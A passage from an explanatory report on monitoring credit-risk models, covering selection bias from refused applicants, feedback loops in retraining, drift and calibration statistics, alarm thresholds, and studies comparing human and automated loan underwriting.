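The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If the lender approves one in 20 of them, each sampled person represents 20 applicants in the next model's training data. The lender doesn't need to assume anything about hidden information, because chance alone decides which of them get a loan.

Suppose the illustrative lender approves 500 people just beyond its cut-off, with an average PD of 10%. Each loan earns $250 but loses an average of $400, so the sample costs the lender about $75,000, slightly less than it loses in a single month from the 37% error. If the PD is right, the lender should see about 50 defaults, give or take 7. If the true rate is 15%, it should see about 75, which will be clearly different.

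Loans of $1,000 instead of $5,000 would cut the cost to $15,000, but people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones. A sample drawn from all applicants can also be much more expensive per dollar lent. With the average loan size and interest rate that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, and an LGD of 50%, a sample like Monedo's would lose about $80 on each $375 loan, or some $158,000 in total. (This is a rough calculation, not Monedo's actual cost.)

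The benefit can be large. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulates models that learn outcomes only for the people they approve.

| Outcomes available for training | AUC among approved people | AUC among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved people only | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Approved people plus random approvals | 0.783 | 0.738 |
| Everyone | 0.779 | 0.777 |

A lender that compared these models only on approved customers would choose the worst one. That model approved no one from a group that made up 15% of applicants, while the model trained on everyone's outcomes approved 59% of the group.

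Random approvals have limits even when the lender can afford the losses. The results take as long to arrive as for any other loan, and a borrower who defaults may be left with debts and a damaged credit record. Lenders also have legal duties not to grant loans that people cannot afford, as the Commonwealth Bank's overdraft case showed. A responsible sample therefore includes only people who can afford the payments and whose PD is not far above the cut-off. The lender will learn little about the riskiest applicants from this sample, but is unlikely to want to approve them anyway.

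### Models retrained on their own approvals

When a lender retrains a model on loans the model approved, each version influences the data for the next. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that this loop disappears if every case enters the data regardless of the decision. Lenders cannot do this for applicants they refuse, who have no loan to repay. A bank that rebuilds its model from its own loans only every few years has the same loop, but it runs more slowly.

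Some errors correct themselves. If the model approves a group of customers whose risk it understates, more of them default than it predicted, and the next version gives the group higher PDs. Until then, the lender loses money on these loans during the outcome lag.

Wrong refusals can last indefinitely. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately simple example in which every applicant would repay, but 90% are of type A and 10% of type B. The first model is slightly biased toward type B, so the lender approves only type B and turns away the other 90%. Everyone approved repays, so the lender has no bad debt, and retraining strengthens the bias until it reaches the maximum the model allows. If the lender had seen outcomes for all applicants, retraining would have removed the bias in one step.

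Errors that cause bad debt can grow if the lender retrains its model too early and counts unfinished loans as repaid. Suppose the true default rate stays at 4%, with a fifth of defaults in the first year and the rest in the second. If half of the training loans are two years old and half are one year old, the observed default rate is 2.4%. If lending then doubles, so that two-thirds of the loans are one year old, the observed rate falls to 1.9%. Training on these loans lowers the model's PDs, so the lender approves more loans, and the next set of training loans is younger still. The lender can prevent this by training only on vintages with complete outcomes, or by using statistical methods that allow for each loan's age.

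It is less certain how much retraining on approvals harms a model in practice. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds in which a lender approved applicants, observed their repayments and retrained its model. The model improved as it gained data, but the share of bad loans among its approvals was still about 6 percentage points higher on average than for a model trained on every applicant's outcome. The gap was largest when the lender approved few applicants. The simulation assumed that applicants never changed and that outcomes arrived immediately, so most lenders face harder conditions.

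Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank with data from Taiwan, China and the United States. The bank started with a random group of customers, then repeatedly added only the new applicants whom its latest model approved. Recall, the share of good applicants whom the model approves, rose markedly. Precision, the share of approved people who repay, stayed level or rose slightly. Yet accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, fell in almost every test, and wrongly approved people made up a growing share of the cases. Someone monitoring only recall and precision would have thought the model was improving.

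Much of this pattern can arise from the counting alone. Take a model that never changes, with 1,000 people in its first group. The bank then adds four more groups but includes only the people it approved:

| | First group | After four more groups |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 500 | 2,500 |
| Approved and defaulted | 200 | 1,000 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 60 | 60 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 240 | 240 |
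| Recall | 89% | 98% |
| Precision | 71% | 71% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 72% |

Recall rises because the bank stops adding the good applicants it refused. The results are therefore strong evidence that a lender can misread its own performance figures, but weaker evidence that retraining made the models much worse.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage without approving applicants at random. The lender sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each refused applicant, then trains the model against a cautious estimate of its errors within that range. How far this model can differ from one trained with full information depends on how many people the lender refuses and how wide the ranges are. In a simulated lending test, the method performed almost as well as one with complete outcomes. It works only if the ranges contain the true chances of repayment. A range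 of 0% to 100% always does, but it gives little protection. A lender that approves a few people at random can check its ranges against real repayments and test each retrained model on the same loans before using it.

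## Statistics that show a model is failing

On the day a model goes live, a lender can test it only indirectly, by comparing new applicants and their scores with earlier ones. After a few months the lender can count missed payments, and after 12 to 24 months it can compare the model's probabilities of default (PDs) with actual defaults. The tests below follow that order.

### Changes in applicants and scores

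The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of applicants has moved since the lender built the model. The lender divides the scores into bands and compares each band's current share of applicants with its original share:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so every change adds to the total. A PSI of 0 means that the binned distribution has not changed.

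| Score band | PD | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 6% | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 3% | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 4 (safest) | 2% | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 0.064 |

The PSI totals 0.064, below the customary first-warning level of 0.1. Yet the average PD has risen from 4% to 4.35%, which means 35 more defaults and $140,000 in extra losses over 10,000 of the illustrative lender's loans. A shift of the same size towards the safest band would have produced the same PSI but lowered the average PD from 4% to 3.65%.

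The lender should therefore report the average PD next to the PSI. The average is not enough by itself, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). Two changes among applicants, such as lower incomes and longer credit histories, can cancel out and leave the average PD unchanged.

A lender can calculate the same index for a single input, but a small data fault will barely change it. In the earlier example of the Commonwealth Bank's error, the share of applicants with housing costs of $0 rises from 10% to 11.8%. The PSI for that input is 0.003, so an alarm set at 0.1 would not have gone off.

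A high PSI can also come from a change in measurement. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that looks up everyone's credit record for marketing. Each lookup adds an enquiry to the person's file. A model that treats enquiries as a sign of risk then gives worse scores to people whose risk hasn't changed.

### Where the warning levels come from

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 needs investigation, and a PSI above 0.25 may mean the lender has to rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 introduction to credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. It calls them arbitrary because Lewis did not connect them to a particular size of shift or to the number of applicants. Some lenders instead use a single alarm threshold of 0.2, which *Evidence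 Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes as typical in financial services.

The number of applicants matters because chance alone pushes the PSI above 0. If nothing has changed, its average value is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applicants. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that is 0.18, which already calls for investigation under the rule of thumb. Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often a lender with ten bands would reach 0.25:

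| Number of customers | No real change | Real change, true PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 200 | 0% | 4% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.03% |

The first column of results shows a serious problem for small portfolios, where almost a quarter of checks would lead the lender to rebuild a sound model. The second column is less serious than it looks, because a true PSI of 0.1 is at the bottom of Lewis's middle range and an accurate measurement should stay below 0.25.

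The significance of a PSI value depends on the number of applicants. With 100 applicants and four bands, chance produces a PSI above 0.078 about one time in 20, so the 0.064 in the example is weak evidence of a change. With 10,000 applicants the equivalent limit is 0.0008, and 0.064 is certainly a real change. The rule of thumb recommends no action in either case.

A lender that acted on every statistically significant change, instead of using the rule of thumb, would get too many alarms. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a group of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. Under a standard test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.15%, but few lenders would rebuild a model because of it. The researchers suggest reporting the overlap between the old and new shares, which is easier to explain to managers. The lender calculates the overlap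 by taking the smaller of the two shares in each band and adding them up. In the earlier example, the overlap is 90%.

Potgieter and colleagues propose an alternative to the population stability index (PSI) that divides the squared change in each band's share by the expected share. Its warning levels depend on the number of customers and on how much change the lender will tolerate. They tried it on anonymized portfolios from a large South African financial company. In a portfolio of 50 borrowers, moving one borrower from the first band to the second raised the PSI from 0.227 to 0.310, which changed its recommendation from "investigate" to "rebuild", while the new statistic stayed at its middle level.

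For large portfolios, however, the new statistic seems too sensitive. In one portfolio of 10,000 customers, each band should have held 5% of them and actually held between 4.4% and 5.7%, which was enough to push the statistic past the threshold for a rebuild. The researchers' suggested tolerance depends on how much the shares vary by chance, so it shrinks as a portfolio grows. A large lender would do better to base its tolerance on how much money a shift would cost. For the illustrative lender, a rise of 0.25 points in the average PD costs about $100,000 a year.

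### Eleven years of LendingClub loans

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tests a toolkit that needs no repayment data. The toolkit combines the PSI of the scores, the PSI of six inputs and two measures of how confident the predictions are. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans in a LendingClub dataset of 1.37 million loans, then applied it to every later year up to 2018.

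| Year | PSI of scores | PSI of inputs | Measures above their limit | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.014 | 0.506 | 2 of 4 | 13% |
| 2011 | 0.243 | 1.402 | 3 of 4 | 15% |
| 2013 | 1.029 | 1.890 | 4 of 4 | 16% |
| 2016 | 0.697 | 1.388 | 4 of 4 | 24% |
| 2017 | 0.817 | 1.683 | 4 of 4 | 27% |
| 2018 | 0.759 | 1.958 | 4 of 4 | 25% |

By 2012, a lender still using the 2008 model would have had good reason to review it. After that, all four measures stayed above their limits every year, so the lender would have learned nothing new from the combined alarm. Solozobov describes the design as a stress test, since a lender would normally update its model over such a long period. The PSI of the scores also did not follow the default rate. It peaked in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted, and was lower in 2017, when 27% did.

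The toolkit's limit for entropy, its measure of uncertainty, looks badly chosen. Entropy runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for a PD of 50%, and the toolkit raises an alarm above 0.5. A model that correctly gave every borrower a PD of 13% would have an entropy of about 0.56 and set off the alarm even though nothing was wrong.

Solozobov also deliberately added random noise to incomes, debt ratios and use of credit. This raised the PSI of the scores by up to 0.92 compared with clean data from the same year, so the index does respond to bad inputs, although a real lender has no clean copy for comparison. The combined alarm was much less useful because its level changed in only one of the ten years.

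In another test, Solozobov left the inputs unchanged and reversed the recorded outcome of up to 25% of loans. None of the four measures moved, because the toolkit calculates them only from applications and scores. The toolkit would have missed the drift behind the 37% error in the mortgage study for the same reason.

Some software estimates a model's accuracy before the outcomes are known. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes one such method, which assumes that the model's PDs are correct and uses them to calculate how many decisions should turn out right. Estimates like this can help when the mix of applicants changes, but they cannot detect PDs that are too low. For the faulty loan book, the method would forecast the same 400 defaults as the model, and 635 borrowers would still default.

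### How Nubank monitors a live model

Nubank's paper *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit model that the digital bank runs every day for more than 100 million customers. The model uses customers' transactions to predict whether they would default if the bank raised their credit limit. A customer counts as having defaulted if they are 65 days late on a payment six months after the prediction. Because the bank has to wait for this outcome, it cannot train the model on its newest data or check the latest predictions against results.

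In the meantime, the bank compares recent data for every input field, including transaction amounts, times and descriptions, with data from the training period. It also tracks totals such as the number of transactions per customer and overall spending. A sudden fall in transactions per customer might mean that people are spending less, or that part of a data feed is missing.

A separate check compares current records with saved copies of them. Transaction records can change after the event, for instance when the bank reverses a pending payment. This check showed that when customers paid off "buy now, pay later" purchases early, the recorded times of their transactions changed, so the training data contained information from after the prediction date. A model trained on such data looks more accurate in tests than it will be in use. The PSI might well have missed the problem, since a few altered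 times may not change the overall distribution.

The account is good evidence that close monitoring is practical even for a very large bank, but weaker evidence that it prevents losses. Nubank employees wrote it, and they give no alarm limits, false-alarm rates or examples of drift that led the bank to change the model.

### Early arrears

The first evidence from borrowers themselves is the number who miss their first payment. A lender can compare it with the number it would expect from earlier vintages at the same age:

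z = (actual − expected) ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of loans and p is the normal share of borrowers who miss the payment. The square root is the standard deviation, which is how much the number of missed payments typically varies by chance. A z above 2 is unusual, and one above 3 is rare.

Suppose 2% of the illustrative lender's customers normally miss their first payment. Among the 833 loans of a typical month, the lender expects 17 missed payments, with a standard deviation of 4. If missed payments rise in line with defaults under the faulty model, the lender will see about 26, and z will be 2.4. Over three months of lending, it expects 50 missed payments, with a standard deviation of 7, but will see 79, so z will be above 4. The lender would have this result about four months after launch, when the fault would have cost it about $0.3 million, compared with $1.9 million after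 24 months.

Thirty-day arrears take longer to appear but are more reliable, because they exclude people who pay a few days late. If 5% of borrowers normally fall at least 30 days behind within six months, one month's loans should produce 42 such cases, with a standard deviation of 6. The faulty model would produce about 66, so one month's loans would be enough for a clear alarm.

Early arrears can change for reasons unrelated to risk. If the lender's payment system fails to collect some first instalments, missed payments rise even though the borrowers are as safe as before. If the lender offers payment holidays, arrears can fall while risk is rising.

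### Ranking power: the KS statistic and the ROC curve

Once enough borrowers have defaulted, the lender can check whether the model put them in the riskier bands. To calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the lender works from the riskiest band to the safest, tracking what share of all defaulters and what share of all repaying customers it has counted so far. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

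With the PDs and expected shares from the first table, the illustrative lender's 10,000 loans produce 120, 150, 90 and 40 defaults in the four bands:

| Bands included | Share of defaulters | Share of repaying customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 1 and 2 | 68% | 49% | 18 points |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The KS statistic is therefore 18%. (A real lender would use every separate score instead of four bands.)

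The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same figures as a graph. For each possible cut-off, the lender plots the share of defaulters on the vertical axis against the share of repaying customers on the horizontal axis, then joins the points. The AUC is the area under this curve. A random ranking gives a diagonal line and an AUC of 0.5. This lender's AUC is 0.61.

The KS statistic is the greatest vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal, so it describes the model at one cut-off, while the AUC covers all cut-offs. Neither necessarily shows how well the model performs at the cut-off the lender uses. For example, the AUC can rise because the model ranks very safe customers better, even though the lender would approve all of them anyway.

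Now suppose the bands produce 90, 130, 110 and 70 defaults. The total is still 400, so the lender has no more bad debt than it expected. But the KS statistic has fallen to 5% and the AUC to 0.53, so the ranking is little better than random. If the lender had to reduce its losses, refusing the band the model rates riskiest would prevent only 90 defaults instead of 120.

A recession that raised every borrower's odds of default equally, as in the earlier example, would leave the KS statistic at 18%.

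### Finding out why the KS statistic has fallen

The KS statistic can fall even when the model has not become worse. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes checking whether chance, a new mix of products or a change in applicants explains the fall before attributing it to the model.

To check whether a fall in the model's performance could be due to chance, the lender repeatedly draws random samples from its old and new loans and recalculates the fall each time, which gives a range of plausible values. If the limit is a 20% fall, the lender looks for causes only if the whole range is above 20%. In one simulated case, the measured fall was 20.5%, but the range included falls below 20%, so the recommendation was only to monitor the model more often.

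This caution is sensible because the KS statistic is often imprecise. For the illustrative lender, a 20% fall is a drop of 3.6 points, from 18% to 14.4%. With 40 defaults, the statistic commonly varies by about 8 points through chance, and even with 400 defaults it varies by about 2.4 points.

Next, Wang adjusts for changes in the product mix. In a simulation with two products, their shares went from 70% and 30% to 30% and 70%. The KS statistic fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, although the model ranked the customers of each product as well as before. When Wang reweighted the old loans to match the new mix and used them as the baseline, the fall was only about 1.5%.

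The lender can also reweight old loans to match the characteristics of current applicants. In one simulation, the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, and the KS statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. The reweighted old loans had a KS statistic of 20.7%, so the change in applicants explained the fall. In another simulation, the KS statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but it was still about 75% for the reweighted old loans, so a change in applicants did not explain the fall. Wang attributes a fall that none of these checks explain to the model itself.

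The method has worked only on simulated data with known causes. To find the weights, Wang trains a second model to tell old applicants from new ones. That model should have an AUC of about 0.5 when the two groups are alike, but in the last simulation its AUC was 0.644 even though the groups were identical by design. The second model had probably fitted chance patterns, which could lead a lender to the wrong explanation.

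The lender has still lost money even if the model is not to blame. If applicants have become harder to rank, the lender still has to make its decisions with a KS statistic of 21.5%. Wang suggests separate cut-offs or temporary volume limits for new products, which a lender may need even if the model is sound.

### Calibration: expected and actual defaults

The most direct test, called a binomial test, compares the number of defaults with the number the model predicted. It uses the same formula for z as the test for early arrears, with the PD as p. Both examples use loans with a PD of 4% that have reached the end of the outcome period.

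| Number of loans | Expected defaults | Standard deviation | Actual defaults | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 6.2 | 63 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 8 | 2.8 | 13 | 1.8 |

In both cases, between 6% and 7% of the loans default, close to the rate in the faulty loan book. If the model were correct, chance would produce 63 or more defaults among 1,000 loans less than once in 1,000 tests, so this result is strong evidence that the model is wrong. Chance would produce 13 or more defaults among 200 loans about 6% of the time, which is not enough to conclude that the model is wrong.

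A lender should test each band as well as the total. In the example where the ranking failed, the total of 400 defaults was exactly as expected, but the safest band had 70 defaults when 40 were expected. The standard deviation for that band was about 6, so its z was 4.8.

The binomial test assumes that borrowers default independently, which is not true in a recession. Suppose the true default rate averages 4% but varies with the economy, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point from year to year. For 1,000 loans, the standard deviation of the number of defaults then rises from 6 to about 12, and 63 defaults have a z of about 2 instead of 3.7. Testing more loans helps only a little. For 10,000 loans, the standard deviation rises from 20 to 102, and 635 defaults have a z of 2.3 instead of 12.

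For this reason, a working paper from the Basel Committee, the main international committee of bank supervisors, concluded that no really powerful test of calibration existed (*Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, 2005). A European Banking Authority staff paper, *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), now proposes a correction to the binomial test that accounts for links between borrowers and between successive periods. The links between periods matter because a lender that tests 24-month results every year counts some of the same months twice, so two alarms in a row may reflect one bad year. The staff paper applies its methods to supervisory data from 2017 to 2024 to look for models whose PDs are persistently wrong.

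The corrected test is better for judging the model, because one bad year is weak evidence that a PD is wrong as a long-run average. The uncorrected test is still a reasonable guide to whether the current loans need attention, since 635 defaults cost the illustrative lender $940,000 more than it planned, whether the cause is a model fault or a recession.

### Combining the tests

Shoeibi and colleagues, who found stable ranking but poor calibration on LendingClub loans, designed their study as a procedure that lenders could reuse. It covers:

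- ranking on the new loans
- the gap between the old model and one trained on new loans
- calibration before and after a change to the constant
- the strength of the link between each input and default
- planted changes, which show how large a shift the procedure can detect

They fixed the limits and the meaning of each pattern before looking at the results. For instance, they classed a model as stable if its AUC fell by less than 0.02 and as degraded if it fell by 0.05 or more. Fixing limits in advance is worth copying because it stops a lender from choosing a limit that makes its model look acceptable.

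The results fitted the pattern for a change in the overall level of defaults, for which the researchers suggest testing a correction to the probabilities of default before retraining the model. Slightly different limits led to the same conclusion. However, only the random forests clearly detected the strongest planted change, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes. The researchers did not base their limits on the cost of errors or test whether the suggested actions work.

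Sudjianto and Zhang describe a simpler way to distinguish a change in applicants from a change in how their data relates to default. The lender matches each new loan with an old one to a similar borrower and compares the model's errors in the two groups. Suppose 1,000 new loans with an average PD of 4% had 63 defaults, while the 1,000 matched old loans had 41. The two groups have similar recorded data, so that data cannot explain the difference of 22. Chance commonly produces a difference of about 10, so this is fairly good evidence that similar borrowers have become riskier. However, the lender can match borrowers only on recorded data, so the new borrowers may differ in other ways.

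### False alarms and where to set the limit

A lender that runs many tests will have false alarms even if every model is sound. If it tests 22 independent inputs and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found this problem in a simulation with mental-health data. With 22 inputs tested at each step, alerts appeared from the start and did not track the actual amount of drift. Meanwhile, precision, the share of positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

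Solozobov cites a similar result from models in use in a company's supply chain. Every drift test was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The table shows two possible limits for the number of missed first payments each month. The lender in the example expects 17 with a correct model and 26 with the faulty one.

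| Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of detecting the fault in a given month | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 missed payments | One every 19 months | 71% | 1.4 months |
| 29 missed payments | One every 24 years | 33% | 3.0 months |

With the higher limit, the fault lasts 1.6 months longer on average and costs about $125,000 more. If staff spend $10,000 investigating each false alarm, the lower limit costs about $6,000 a year more than the higher one. The lower limit is therefore cheaper if such faults occur more than about once in 20 years. Waiting for two alarms in a row at the lower limit takes 3.4 months on average to detect the fault, so it is no better than using the higher limit.

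The calculation assumes that staff investigate the tenth false alarm as carefully as the first. Solozobov warns that people tire of alerts that don't explain how to respond. A lender that runs one test a month on each of 25 models, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have about 15 false alarms a year. It could reasonably set lower alert limits for its largest loan books and higher ones elsewhere.

### What the statistics cannot settle

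The right response to a doubtful result depends partly on what staff already know. The 13 defaults among 200 loans are about four times as likely if the true default rate is 6.35% as they are if it is 4%. If staff already thought there was a 10% chance of such a fault, perhaps because the lender had just started accepting customers from a new website, the result raises that chance to about 30%. Another month of lending then has an expected cost of about $24,000, so a $10,000 investigation is worthwhile even though the result is not statistically significant.

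If staff had put the chance at 1%, the result would raise it to only about 4%. The expected cost of another month would be $3,000, so waiting for more data would make sense. The loan data are the same in both cases, and the lender has to get the starting estimate from people who know what has changed in the business.

A statistic cannot show whether a shift is harmful. A population stability index (PSI) of 0.3 after an advertising campaign may mean that the lender has attracted riskier people, perhaps deliberately, and priced their loans correctly, or that it has attracted people whose risk its model misjudges. To find out which before the loans mature, someone has to learn who the new customers are and why they applied.

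Even a clear alarm does not show which remedy to use. The 63 defaults among 1,000 loans could come from a recession, a data fault or one bad source of customers. In a recession, raising everyone's PDs may be right. But if all the extra defaults came from one website, the same correction would raise the PD of other customers whose true PD is 4% to 6.35%, just above the lender's break-even rate. The lender would refuse them and lose an expected profit of $90 on each, when it only needed to stop or reprice loans from the website.

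## What human reviewers add and what they cost

A person who reads a loan application can notice facts missing from the statistics, such as a house that needs a new roof or an employer that has just announced job cuts. The lender pays for this in salaries, and in lost profit when the reviewer refuses someone who would have repaid. Studies reach opposite conclusions about whether review reduces losses, largely because they compare it with different alternatives and because the reviewers worked under different incentives.

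### Risk managers at a European mortgage bank

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) provides the best evidence for human review. It covers 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank's system rated each application from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and calculated its loan-to-value ratio (LTV). A loan officer could approve the safer applications alone. Riskier ones also needed a risk manager's approval, and the system automatically rejected the worst, fewer than 1% of applications.

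The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by email or telephone, and usually decided within a day or two. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment. They had not budgeted for the work and did not earn enough to pay for it, so the risk manager refused the loan.

The reviewed loans were riskier to begin with, and 3.18% of them defaulted within 24 months, against 2.81% of the others. Comparing these rates directly would make review look useless, so Berg used two fairer comparisons.

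One comparison uses a change in the bank's review rules. Until April 2009, only loans with an LTV above 100% needed review by a risk manager. In May 2009, the bank extended the requirement to loans rated 6 to 8 with an LTV between 90% and 100%, and to loans rated 8 with an LTV between 72% and 90%. Defaults fell for all loan types as the economy improved, but the odds of default fell by almost 60% more for the newly reviewed loans than for the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, and the extra drop came suddenly in May 2009.

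The other comparison is between loans on either side of the new threshold. Among loans with an LTV between 90% and 100%, those rated 5 needed no review, and 4.36% defaulted. Those rated 6 needed review, and only 2.54% defaulted, although 6 is the worse rating. After allowing for the usual increase in risk between ratings, Berg estimates that review cut the odds of default by 66%. There was no such drop between the same two ratings before May 2009.

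Loan officers could have biased this comparison by changing customers' details to avoid review, as officers at another bank re-entered data to get loans approved. If they had moved their worst applications from a rating of 6 to a rating of 5, defaults would have been higher just outside the reviewed group even if the risk managers' reviews had no effect. The bank's records included the officers' first entries, so Berg repeated the analysis using the rating each application would have had based on those entries. The estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

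The risk managers achieved this while approving about 80% of the applications they saw. If 5% of applicants would default within two years without review, and 2.5% of those approved after review default, then the refused 20% would have defaulted at a rate of 15%, because 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%. Out of 100 applicants, the risk managers would refuse 20, of whom three would have defaulted and 17 would not.

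The average reviewed application was for €139,000, and the bank expected to recover 69% of the balance after a default, so three defaults would cost about €129,000. At a margin of roughly 1% a year, the 20 refused loans would have earned some €56,000 in two years. Review therefore saves the bank about €73,000 for every 100 borrowers, before the risk managers' salaries. (The true saving could be smaller, because many of the 17 would have gone on paying interest for years.)

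Berg attributes the result to opposed incentives. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent, while risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. Risk managers could have avoided blame by refusing everyone, but the bank informally expected them to accept a certain share of applicants. The risk managers' greater experience does not seem to explain the result, since review helped as much when the loan officer was experienced. It is harder to rule out that any second reader who was far from the customer would have caught the same problems.

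The study also compares risk managers with loan officers who had a reason to approve loans. It does not show that the risk managers would have done better than a more accurate model or a stricter cut-off.

### Loan officers on volume pay

An experiment at one of the largest American commercial banks tested what happens when loan officers gain from approving loans. In 2005, the bank moved about half of its small-business loan officers in New England from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. It chose them according to which old personnel computer system held their records, so the choice was unrelated to their performance. In *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2013) compared the two groups before and after the change, using more than 30,000 applications.

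Paying loan officers by volume raised approvals by 31% and the average loan size by 15%, and halved the time they took to decide. The share of loans that defaulted within 12 months rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%.

The officers interviewed each applicant and then gave their own risk rating, which should have captured what the standard data missed. When officers were paid by loan volume, these ratings became more favourable and counted for twice as much in the decision, but they did not help predict who would default. Officers also approved more loans in the second half of the month, when each extra loan raised their bonus by more.

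The bank's loans still seem to have been profitable on average, because defaults were fairly low at the time. The riskiest of the extra loans probably lost money, since their interest rates were barely higher than those on safe loans. A bank that relies on its loan officers to guard against a faulty model should therefore first check how it pays them.

### Human underwriters against machines

The most direct comparison of human and machine underwriting (deciding whether to grant a loan and on what terms) comes from a large American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either the machine or a person, which led to some 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the machine's loans had a 6.8% lower default rate, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. They were also 10.2%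 more profitable, partly because the machine set higher interest rates.

The machine was fairly simple. In an online appendix, Jansen and colleagues explain that it estimated the risk of default with a regression equation, while the human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted applicants into a few risk tiers. The underwriters were therefore partly using a cruder version of the same method.

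Underwriters' incentives explain some of the gap. The lender restricted loans with a loan-to-value ratio (LTV) above 125% for high-risk borrowers, and it competed with other lenders for each loan. Underwriters who wanted to win more loans had reason to favour risky borrowers just below the limit and offer them low rates. Among loans just below the limit, the 36-month default rate was 8 percentage points (38%) lower for machine-approved loans than for human-approved ones.

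In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people matched the machine on simple, low-risk loans and fell behind on complex ones. This casts doubt on lenders' common practice of automating the easy cases and leaving the difficult ones to people. But a complex loan in this study was one whose default was hard to predict from the recorded data. A case can also be difficult because an important fact is missing from the record, and a person may be able to find that fact.

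Liu found a similar result for small-business loans, where a machine-learning model used recorded information substantially better than loan officers did. Such findings support the view of risk modeller Tony Hughes, who argues in *To Model or Not to Model?* (2025) that even a flawed model is usually safer than undocumented human judgement, and that underwriters should override a model only for compelling reasons.

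Some banks claim much larger gains from automation. In February 2026, Herman Gref, chief executive of the Russian bank Sberbank, said that its credit losses were 60% lower than with manual processes and that AI made 99.9% of decisions about individuals (Interfax, *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward*, 2026). The 60% is the bank's own figure, and the report does not explain how the bank calculated it. If people now handle mainly the difficult loans, or if the manual figure comes from a worse period for the economy, much of the difference could be unrelated to automation.

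### Review during the pandemic

The car lender's experiment took place in a fairly stable economy. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) examines American car loans from 2018 to 2022 and finds that human underwriters did better than machines after COVID-19 struck.

The finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen automated noticeably more of their loan decisions above certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and below these scores were otherwise similar. Before the pandemic, automated and human-decided loans defaulted at similar rates. Afterwards, Khoei estimates, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months.

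That figure is hard to take literally, because only 0.3% of the loans in this sample defaulted within 12 months. Crossing one of the credit score cutoffs changed the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults by 12 or more. A second comparison, between whole lenders, is easier to believe. Defaults within 12 months rose by 1.2 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at those that also used human underwriters. That is still large compared with the average default rate of 1.2%, and the lenders may have differed in other ways.

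Compared with automated loans, the underwriters' loans became smaller and shorter, with lower loan-to-value ratios. Khoei argues that the underwriters knew which industries were cutting jobs and distrusted credit scores inflated by payment holidays and government support. The gap narrowed later, probably because lenders had updated their models.

Everyone knew about the pandemic, so the underwriters did not need to read applications to learn of the shock. A lender can use the same knowledge to lower its LTV limit for every new loan at once, without retraining the model or waiting for defaults. This would also have been easier than finding more underwriters. Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting cut the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points, which Khoei attributes to overstretched staff and difficulty hiring.

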